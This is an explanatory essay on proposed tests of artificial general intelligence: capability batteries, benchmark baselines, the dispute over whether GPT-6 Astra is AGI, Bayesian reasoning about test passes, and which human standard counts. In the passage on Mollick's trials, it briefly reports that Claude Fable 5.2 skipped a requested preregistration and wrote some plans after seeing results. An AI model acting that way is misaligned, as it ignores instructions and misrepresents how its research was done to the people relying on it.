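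Unclear goals also make a task harder. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* points out that GDPval's tasks come with detailed descriptions, whereas the freelance briefs leave much unsaid. Mollick ran into this problem when he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He rejected the first version as accurate but too dull, and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but found none of them on its own. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions. A freelancer would normally clear up unclear instructions by talking to the client, but the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require this.

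In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark called APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks, even the freelance projects, are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

The human standard also differs between tests. OSWorld's students were new to the software, while the Remote Labor Index compares an AI with a specialist who was paid to do the same project. Its organisers kept 240 of 550 projects, partly for their professional quality, so the human score is 100% by design, though a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fail.

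No single freelancer could do all the projects either. They span 23 categories of work, so if they were spread evenly, a specialist in one category could do about

1 / 23 = 4%

of them. Many freelancers have skills in several categories, but few can design jewellery, animate an advertisement and draw up a floor plan to a professional standard. Fable 5's 15.8% may therefore be more than most individual freelancers could manage across the whole index, although a client with any one of these projects would usually get better work by hiring the specialist.

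## Test batteries taken from the psychology of human abilities

When an agent gets an expenses claim wrong, its score doesn't show whether it misread a receipt, forgot an instruction or misunderstood the rules. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, and for over a century they have dealt with it by giving many short tests, each aimed at a particular ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, October 2025) and Google DeepMind's framework (Burnell and colleagues, March 2026) propose doing the same for AI.

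### How psychologists separate abilities

Hendrycks's team based its battery on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges mental abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits or finding the rule behind a pattern. The middle level contains broad abilities, including acquired knowledge, processing speed and reasoning about new problems. The top level is a single general factor, called *g*. According to *A Definition of AGI*, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly. The paper cites critics of the theory but does not discuss them.

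The scheme comes from correlations between people's abilities. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden variables that could produce these correlations.

Suppose psychologists give a large group two vocabulary tests and two tests of rotating shapes in the mind. A vocabulary test and a rotation test have a correlation of 0.4, but two tests of the same kind have a correlation of 0.7. A simple model of each person's score on a test is

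score = *a* × general factor + *b* × broad ability + everything else.

If the factors are independent and on a standard scale, two tests of different kinds should correlate at *a*², and two of the same kind at *a*² + *b*². Here *a*² is 0.4 and *b*² is 0.3. The general factor accounts for the 0.4 that all four tests share, and the extra 0.3 is evidence of a separate ability behind each pair. With more tests, psychologists can divide the broad abilities into narrow ones in the same way.

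These correlations might arise because something affects all of a person's abilities at once, or because the abilities depend on one another. Fourati favours dependence, and cites research in which a poor working memory or slow processing held back people's reasoning. Either explanation would produce a general factor. But both concern how human minds work. Software may have no such common cause, and its abilities may depend on one another in different ways.

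### A hundred points for a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* requires an AGI to think at least as well as a well-educated adult, and across as wide a range. It measures this with a score out of 100, with ten points for each of ten domains adapted from the CHC broad abilities. The table shows one task from each domain and the points that two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
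|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich usually takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Calculate the chance that too many passengers turn up for an overbooked flight | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning | 0 | 7 |
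| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
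| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The battery describes tasks rather than providing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can give the tasks to a model and mark the answers, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the battery harder to memorise and slower to go out of date, but two careful markers could reach different totals.

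Many tasks have a definite pass mark, but the marks correspond to quite different levels of human ability. The science points require the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for university credit. Roughly a fifth of candidates or fewer get that grade. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles. On the task of listing uses for a pencil, the model only has to match a typical well-educated adult.

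At most about one person in ten in the Raven's comparison population could therefore score 100 on the whole battery, even if everything else were easy. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a person with full marks would be "highly proficient" and have mastered everything tested, which takes more than a degree. It gives no total score for any group of people, so we can't convert GPT-5's 57 into a percentile or tell whether an ordinary graduate would score 60 or 90.

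A few tasks have no real human equivalent. Three of the ten visual points are for generating pictures and short videos, such as a grizzly bear catching a fish. A well-educated adult without special software can at best imagine such scenes. The paper defends these tasks as an indirect measure of imagination, but two of GPT-5's four visual points came from them.

### What GPT-5's total hides

GPT-5 scores full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage. These scores measure, on one scale, the jagged profile that people often describe from anecdotes.

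In the memory tests, the tester gives the model something new, such as a 3,000-word story, a named cipher or the hobbies of several fictional people. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, the tester asks about it in a new session, and the model can't search the internet. In another test, the user tells the model to use a certain phrase or sign-off and checks a week later whether it still does so without a reminder. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any points on these tests.

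A model can score zero in the battery on an ability it partly has. It gets the four points for avoiding false statements only if its error rate on a factual quiz is below 5%, so rates of 6% and 60% both score zero. GPT-4 also scored zero for reasoning, but it had passed the bar exam, so it is hard to believe that it could not reason at all.

The zero for memory storage comes closer to showing a real lack of the ability. Training sets the internal weights of a model like GPT-5, and using the model doesn't change them. A new session starts blank unless the surrounding software supplies notes. Users often work around this by keeping everything relevant in one very long session. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that this one is inefficient and fails for jobs that build up weeks of context.

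The rules are less clear about how to score a product that keeps its own notes between sessions. They forbid external tools, such as internet search, in the memory tests, but they don't specify whether a built-in notebook is external. Up to ten points could depend on the answer. Memory features already make a large difference within a single session, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

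The paper warns against relying on the total score. A system could score 90 with a zero for memory storage and behave like a person with amnesia, so testers should publish the score for each domain as well. This warning fits the paper's comparison of the mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. Adding up the domain scores conflicts with that comparison, because a high score in one domain can then make up for a low score in another.

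Fourati proposes an alternative that penalises uneven profiles. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages, the generalised mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* between −1 and 1 and averages the results. GPT-5's score drops from 58% to 24% (Fourati's starting figure is a point higher than the paper's current total) and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. By the same method, a system with 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth would drop from 90% to about 38%.

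These figures depend partly on an arbitrary choice of what to substitute for a score of zero. When *p* is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make the result zero. Fourati replaces zeros with 0.0001% and gets 16% for GPT-5. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. The 24% figure would rise less, to about 36%.

Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the same model would have scored higher on an easier set of puzzles.

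If a strict rule counted only the lowest domain, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which would hide a great deal of progress. The profile avoids both this problem and the opposite one. Fourati's objection applies only to scores below 100, since a system with any weakness that the battery measures can't reach 100.

### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old models. The best 2026 models would probably score higher on the battery, but their totals can't be worked out from results on other tests. For example, the battery links ARC-AGI-3 to a skill called adaptation, on which GPT-5 scored zero. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on most ARC-AGI-3 levels in tests by ARC Prize, so it would presumably pass an adaptation test, but that would add only one of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked.

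Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that ordinary research and engineering will close most of the gap. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the battery, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he said that the newest models had made him more confident in this forecast. A system could score 95 with only five out of ten for memory storage, so the forecast is for something slightly short of the battery paper's definition of AGI.

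### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

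The list draws on correlations between test scores, and also on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. These other sources can show that two abilities are separate where ordinary test scores might not. For instance, people can sometimes learn a skill without being able to learn facts.

To assess a system, testers would first give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay secret so that developers can't train on them, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, since a model may be good at multiple-choice questions and poor at open ones. Some should be easy for people, because machines can fail those too.

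Testers would then give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. For each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of this sample that it outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

Testers still need a rule for combining results from several tasks into one score per faculty. They could take a simple average or use a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. Burnell and colleagues think the statistical model might be more reliable. They also want testers to report the uncertainty in each score, partly because an AI model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

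The framework describes three hypothetical systems. The first is below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties and would probably struggle with some real situations. The second is above the median on all ten and would probably do well in many situations. The third, the most capable, is at the 99th percentile on all ten.

Being above the median on everything is harder than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty separately. But few people are above average at everything. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal curve, the share of people above the median on all ten would be

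1 / (10 + 1) = 9%.

If the faculties were unrelated, the figure would be about one person in a thousand. The percentages in a system's profile therefore understate how unusual a person with the same profile would be.

Burnell and colleagues are cautious even about the system at the 99th percentile. They say it can match almost anyone in the sample, but that the sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, about ten would still beat the system on any one faculty. And the chance that the sample includes someone with a one-in-a-million talent is only about

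1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%.

A stricter test would require the system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues mention this in a footnote but say the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to estimate. One unusually gifted volunteer could raise it a lot. Their chart's caption nevertheless describes the most capable system as beating the sample maximum, so the standards in the text and the caption differ slightly.

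### The tests that exist so far

The three profiles are imaginary because most of the battery did not exist when the framework appeared. Burnell and colleagues list useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, including Humanity's Last Exam. But many good benchmarks are fully public, and the team found large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

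To fill the gaps, Google launched a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, its platform for data science competitions. In the announcement, Burnell and colleagues invited tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. Entrants could try their tests on leading models. Burnell and colleagues did not ask them to test people, so even a winning entry would need a human baseline before it could contribute to a profile.

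### How the two batteries differ

Although their lists differ, both proposals measure ten areas, leave out most physical skill and predict uneven results. The main difference between them is what a score means.

| | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | Pass marks meant to represent a highly proficient, well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education |
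| Result | A total out of 100, with a profile | A percentile for each faculty, with no total |
| Can strengths make up for weaknesses? | Yes, in any total below 100 | No |
| What would count as AGI | A score of 100 | No fixed threshold, but a lag in any faculty rules out human generality |
| Memory aids | External tools off in the memory tests | Built-in tools count as part of the system |
| Speed | One of the ten domains | Measured separately |

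Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind say that earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks battery, do not cover all of human cognition or compare machines robustly with people. The second criticism is fair. But Hendrycks's team has scored two models, while the DeepMind paper reports no scores, so the Hendrycks team's rough measurements may be more useful for now, despite their known faults.

Whether memory aids are allowed could also reverse a system's result. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so a model that writes good notes and consults them a week later would get credit for remembering, provided the people in the sample could take notes too. The same model might get no credit under a strict reading of the Hendrycks rules.

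### Abilities that need not go together in machines

As with exams, the main objection to giving these batteries to machines is that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in software. A short battery would then reveal much less about a machine than about a person.

In an appendix to *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks's team accepts that tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict people's other scores but may not do so for AI. The team therefore gives reasoning the same ten points as every other domain and treats each score as a measure of that domain only. This is a good answer for the ten domains, because nobody has to infer a model's memory from its mathematics score.

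The same problem arises within each domain, where a few tasks have to represent a whole ability. A model gets full marks for science if it is proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology. That shortcut is sensible for a well-educated person, but a machine can be good at one part of an ability and bad at another. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and none for adaptation, although both are part of on-the-spot reasoning. The battery partly allows for this by setting the Raven's puzzles once in words and once in pictures. Testers are also told to rephrase questions and not to assume that a good score on one dataset means the model can do the task.

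Some evidence suggests that abilities are correlated across AI models. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies in which the capabilities of various systems correlated highly with the amount of computing used to train them. Models trained with more computing tended to be better at many things, which looks rather like a general factor.

But a correlation shows only that models come in a similar order on different tests. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 in memory. The correlation between the two subjects is perfect, yet all three models have terrible memories. This can happen because the models are ranked on a human scale, so their typical score can differ from subject to subject. When a whole population of people is ranked against itself, the typical person is at the 50th percentile in every subject by definition, so a strong correlation keeps most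 people's profiles fairly even.

Burnell and colleagues answer the objection by calling their list a starting point. They expect that some parts of human cognition will not matter for machines. Machines may also have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world through laser scanning. In their view, a system that lags behind people on any of the ten faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence, but researchers still have to find out how a given weakness affects real work.

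Neither answer covers an ability that the battery leaves out. A person who does well on all ten parts is probably good at the missing ability too, but a machine has to be tested on it. GPT-5 scored 29 points out of 30 across the knowledge, reading and mathematics tests, and those results gave no sign of its zero for long-term memory.

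## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, held against the proposed tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might be AGI before anyone had published a score for it on either battery. He told reporters that people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he added, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

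Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The AGI Society pointed out that neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold.

Earlier in the year, Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He didn't give a stricter definition in September, and under the earlier one he already considered AGI achieved before Astra's release.

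OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes, and Brockman's position was vaguer than the headlines suggest. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called the concept "blurry" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what people will call AGI, so a test of Astra could hardly refute him. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* complains that nobody can disprove AGI as long as it is a feeling.

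OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) connects the launch to that definition. Nobody has shown that Astra meets it. Much valuable work is physical, and the evidence is against Astra even for desk work, since the newer GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's trials.

### Which tests Astra had taken

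The AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the comparison separates results for Astra from results for earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which the Society found no comparable test. The first four rows below come from that comparison, and the others give the status of three newer proposals.

| Proposed test | Evidence about Astra |
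|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize tested Astra itself |
| OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam | OpenAI reported scores for Astra itself |
| Turing's imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| The Hendrycks battery | Published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 only |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | No published profile of any system |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | No well-known trial of any system |

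The Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra AGI. Diario TI stresses that a missing result is not a failure. Astra seems likely to pass some of the tests. GPT-4.5 fooled most interrogators in five-minute conversations, so Astra could presumably do the same if given a suitable persona.

However, a new model can do worse than its predecessor on some tasks. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in Artificial Analysis' tests of customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning about long documents. Both models scored 61 overall on the company's index, behind models from Anthropic and Meta. Crediting Astra with an older model's pass therefore requires repeating the test.

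The Lovelace test, which requires a system to produce something its designers cannot explain, may be too easy to be very informative. The designers of a large neural network can't fully explain most of its output, so a model might pass because it is hard to understand, without being especially creative.

The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The work is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra should not be credited with finding the argument.

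Suppose one model passes the first seven of ten tests and another passes the last seven. Their developer can truthfully say that its models have passed all ten, yet each model fails three. Neither could do a job that requires the abilities measured by both the first and tenth tests. A company could sell a service that sends each request to the right model, and a customer might reasonably treat that service as one system. The service should then take all ten tests itself, because it can also choose the wrong model or make mistakes when passing work between models.

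### How researchers responded

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) summarises a blog post in which Marcus accepted that Astra had made important progress in areas such as programming, but saw no evidence that it had the general abilities conventional definitions require.

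Marcus also pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. The consultancy Forrester objects that Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition and then switched to a list that partly describes superintelligence. The list is so hard that failing it would not show that AGI is absent, but passing eight of the ten tasks would still be strong evidence of generality, and Huang had offered no list.

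Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived and was "barely competent". It had published its criteria in August 2025, so it is hard to accuse Forrester of fitting them to Astra. The criteria are building tools, learning new skills and collaborating. Forrester gave Astra full credit for tools because the model wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3. It gave learning a bare pass because Astra loses what it learns when the session ends, and it found collaboration unreliable.

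The verdict depends on a weak sense of "general", because Forrester's first stage requires only that a system work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which would describe many specialised programs. The evidence about tools also needs qualifying, because ARC Prize saw Astra write those libraries in a separate harness that let it run code, and somebody had already provided that harness.

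ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI fits what Chollet said in the spring. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he thought any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, which is a weaker claim than the one in the headline.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning about new problems and efficient adaptation, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Rebecca Johnson goes further in the same article, saying that she does not believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition or measurement to judge it against. Her reason supports withholding judgement, since without a standard nobody can show that Astra falls short either.

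Others think AGI arrived years ago. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviews Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but not very good. On this view, Astra is a better general system but not the first. The distinction is useful, but AGI in the sense of matching human ability needs both breadth and a fairly high level of ability.

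Musser also quotes two early AGI researchers who think something is still missing. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet, which is similar to Chollet's point about prior experience. Ben Goertzel says Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. His first criticism is weaker than it sounds, because a machine that matched people exactly would also do nothing they couldn't. The relevant measure is how much of Goertzel's work Astra could do, which he doesn't address in this remark.

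Researchers had already debated much of this in early 2026, after an essay in *Nature* claimed that AGI was already here. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the essay changes the term's historical meaning. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that success on a selected set of tasks was never enough.

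Their reply is strongest on that last point. Their argument that language models only approximate intelligence statistically is harder to reconcile with the definition they cite. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. A statistical approximation that achieved those goals as well as people do would meet this definition, however it worked internally.

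### What a pass is evidence of

How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how often systems that aren't general also pass. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(general | pass) = P(pass | general) × P(general) / P(pass).

Take 1,000 imaginary AI systems, of which 100 are general. Before any test, the chance that one of them is general is therefore 10%. Suppose a general system passes a certain test 90% of the time, and a specialised one passes 30% of the time because its developers could train it on similar tasks. Then 90 general systems pass, along with 270 of the 900 specialised ones. The chance that a system which passed is general is

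90 / (90 + 270) = 25%.

Now suppose the organisers keep the tasks secret, so that only 5% of the specialised systems pass. That is 45 systems, and the chance becomes

90 / (90 + 45) = 67%.

Secret tasks make a pass stronger evidence of generality because fewer of the other systems can pass, though the general systems are no better than before. Some general systems might also fail the secret tasks, but even if only 60% of them passed, 60 of the 105 systems that passed would be general, or 57%.

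These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones for any test of AGI. ARC-AGI-3 probably falls between the two cases. Its private games were secret, but developers could learn the format from the public ones, and a program built for the competition scored 72.6%.

A failure can be more informative than a pass. In the first case, ten general systems and 630 specialised ones fail, so a failure lowers the chance that a system is general from 10% to 1.6%. This assumes that general systems rarely fail, which is doubtful for a test that requires them to imitate people.

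People who start with different beliefs can also disagree after seeing the same pass. With the 30% figure, someone who began at 50% should move to 75%, while someone who began at 1% should move only to about 3%. Brockman and Marcus may therefore disagree about Astra partly because they disagreed before its release.

A second test adds evidence of generality if it rules out some of the specialised systems that passed the first. Suppose a specialised system has a 30% chance of passing the second test, whether or not it passed the first. Then 81 general and 81 specialised systems would pass both, and the chance that a system which passed both is general would be 50%, up from 25% after the first test alone. If the tests were so similar that every system that passed the first also passed the second, the chance would stay at 25%. Ten coding benchmarks may therefore be weaker evidence of generality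 than one coding benchmark and one test of memory.

### Who chooses the tasks

The calculation assumes that readers see the failures as well as the passes, but the developer usually decides which results to announce. If a specialised system has a 30% chance of passing each of 20 unrelated tests, it will pass six on average, and an announcement that lists only the passes will make it look general.

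Developers can also choose among several runs of the same test. Live Science reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and the published version gave 99.9%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attributed such changes to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with small changes in search of the highest score. The two figures may simply come from different settings, because ARC Prize lists both, one for Astra's maximum reasoning effort and the other for a lower setting. Both results are genuine, but picking the best of six settings after seeing all the scores slightly overstates the performance a user should expect.

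The choice of definition matters even more than the choice of results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. The paper examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considers, only those based on task performance support the claim. Definitions based on psychological profiles or on learning new skills do not, and economic definitions are inconclusive without evidence that AI is replacing workers.

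One author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to revision. Astra's success at unfamiliar games would improve its standing under the definitions based on learning. Neither point undermines the main argument that a claim of general intelligence extends only to the kinds of tasks used to support it, and that whoever makes the claim usually chooses those tasks.

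The natural reply is that no one tests a person on everything either. Employers infer general competence from a sample of work, and a system that does expert-level work in many fields has shown the competence that matters, even if it can't solve every puzzle a sceptic invents. Brockman made a similar argument, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, when he said that "these models" were solving 100-year-old mathematical problems and could also help the economy and people's personal lives.

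Astra's breadth is the best argument for the claim, because breadth is hard to fake. Axios reports that Astra helped to improve a result about gaps between prime numbers, and OpenAI says it can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. Few specialised systems could do all three, so together they are stronger evidence than three results in mathematics would be. Brockman's use of the plural weakens the argument, though, because it combines the work of several models. A demonstration also shows only that Astra can succeed, not how often it fails.

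Drawing the tasks at random would answer much of the objection. Suppose an outsider picked 30 computer jobs at random from a national list of occupations, and Astra did every one to a professional standard. A system that failed a tenth of such jobs would manage that only

0.9³⁰ = 4%

of the time. If OpenAI had chosen the 30 jobs, the same perfect record would give no such assurance.

### Mollick's "almost"

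Ethan Mollick tried the broad approach in November with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing, he judged it by his computer-only definition of AGI, which requires performing at the level of most experts at most tasks. He called the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

In one trial, Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a game console. Mollick could find no public instructions, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard. It wrote six games, which worked on the first try. In another trial, he told it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and planned a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were about to fund. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students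 had produced the plan. He stopped before launch because he doubted the service would give customers good value.

Fable also wrote a research paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Fable found that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the study's design was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to preregister the study, but it didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

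Mollick's definition is looser than it sounds. A system could match 51% of experts at 51% of tasks and none at the rest, which would satisfy both uses of "most" while it matched an expert in only

0.51 × 0.51 = 26%

of all comparisons. He seems to have applied a stricter standard, because he withheld the title over weaknesses of taste and judgement within tasks that Fable otherwise did well.

Mollick's judgement is easier to assess than Huang's because readers can see the definition, the instructions and much of the work. He doesn't work for the developer, although he had access to the model before its public launch. But he chose the tasks himself, gave none of them to human experts for comparison, and had not fully checked the results of the research paper.

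## Which people, and what percentile, should count

Proposals for testing AGI compare machines with ordinary people, skilled workers or the best person at each task, and these standards differ widely in difficulty. Mollick compared Fable 5.2 with experts and called it "almost" AGI. It would probably have passed if compared with ordinary adults, since few of them could write six working games or a research paper in economics.

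### The ordinary person

The argument for using an ordinary person as the standard is that people are the main example of general intelligence, and an average adult surely has it. A definition that the average adult fails must therefore describe something else, such as expertise or genius. Definitions often do this by accident. For example, "anything a human can do on a computer" includes proving new theorems, which only a few people can do, even though the phrase sounds like a description of a normal person.

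Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, avoids choosing a single human standard by using two terms. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later, so the choice of human standard alone shifts his forecast by several years.

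In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus objects to a similar statement by Legg that AGI has to beat typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Marcus calls this a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts from where he and Legg had put them in a public discussion the year before. But according to a 2023 DeepMind paper, Legg and Goertzel used the term in a close sense early on, to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent evidence, but it predates the dispute.

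A better objection to the average-person standard is that it would make announcements of AGI misleading. People have spent years discussing AGI because it might make scientific discoveries, automate research or outwit the people in charge of it, and most adults can do none of these things. Anyone who has read those discussions would expect an AGI to have these abilities, but a machine that met the average-person standard might not.

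Those who favor the average person as the standard answer that the most extreme of these warnings are about superintelligence, which already has its own name. They also worry that a very high bar lets people dismiss rapid progress as "not AGI" until it is too late to prepare. Both sides have a point, and they disagree mostly about terminology. The reply underestimates ordinary ability, though, because a company could run a million copies of an average worker day and night, which would have large consequences even if no copy ever had an original idea.

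The average person is also a poor standard for specialised tasks. Most people outside Hungary speak no Hungarian, so their median score on a Hungarian test would be zero, and a program that knew ten words would beat it. Legg avoids this problem by counting only tasks that people can typically do, but that leaves out most professional work.

Another solution is to compare the machine with the median person after a month of training. Most people in the world can't play chess, but many could play passably after a month of lessons. This is roughly what an employer expects of a new recruit, and it gives people some credit for their ability to learn. But the month is arbitrary. It is long enough to learn to run a shop till but far too short to learn surgery, so the median trainee surgeon would still be easy to beat. The rule also has to specify whether the machine gets a month of instruction too,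 because that determines whether the test measures how well it learns or what it already knows.

### Skilled adults and DeepMind's levels

The 2023 DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, compares machines with adults who have the skill being tested. For English writing, the comparison group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. The paper sets out five levels above "No AI" and applies them to narrow and general systems.

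| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
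| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

A general system has to reach the level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The ratings date from September 2023. A September 2025 revision renamed the fourth level but kept the old examples, so the table doesn't show where current models belong.

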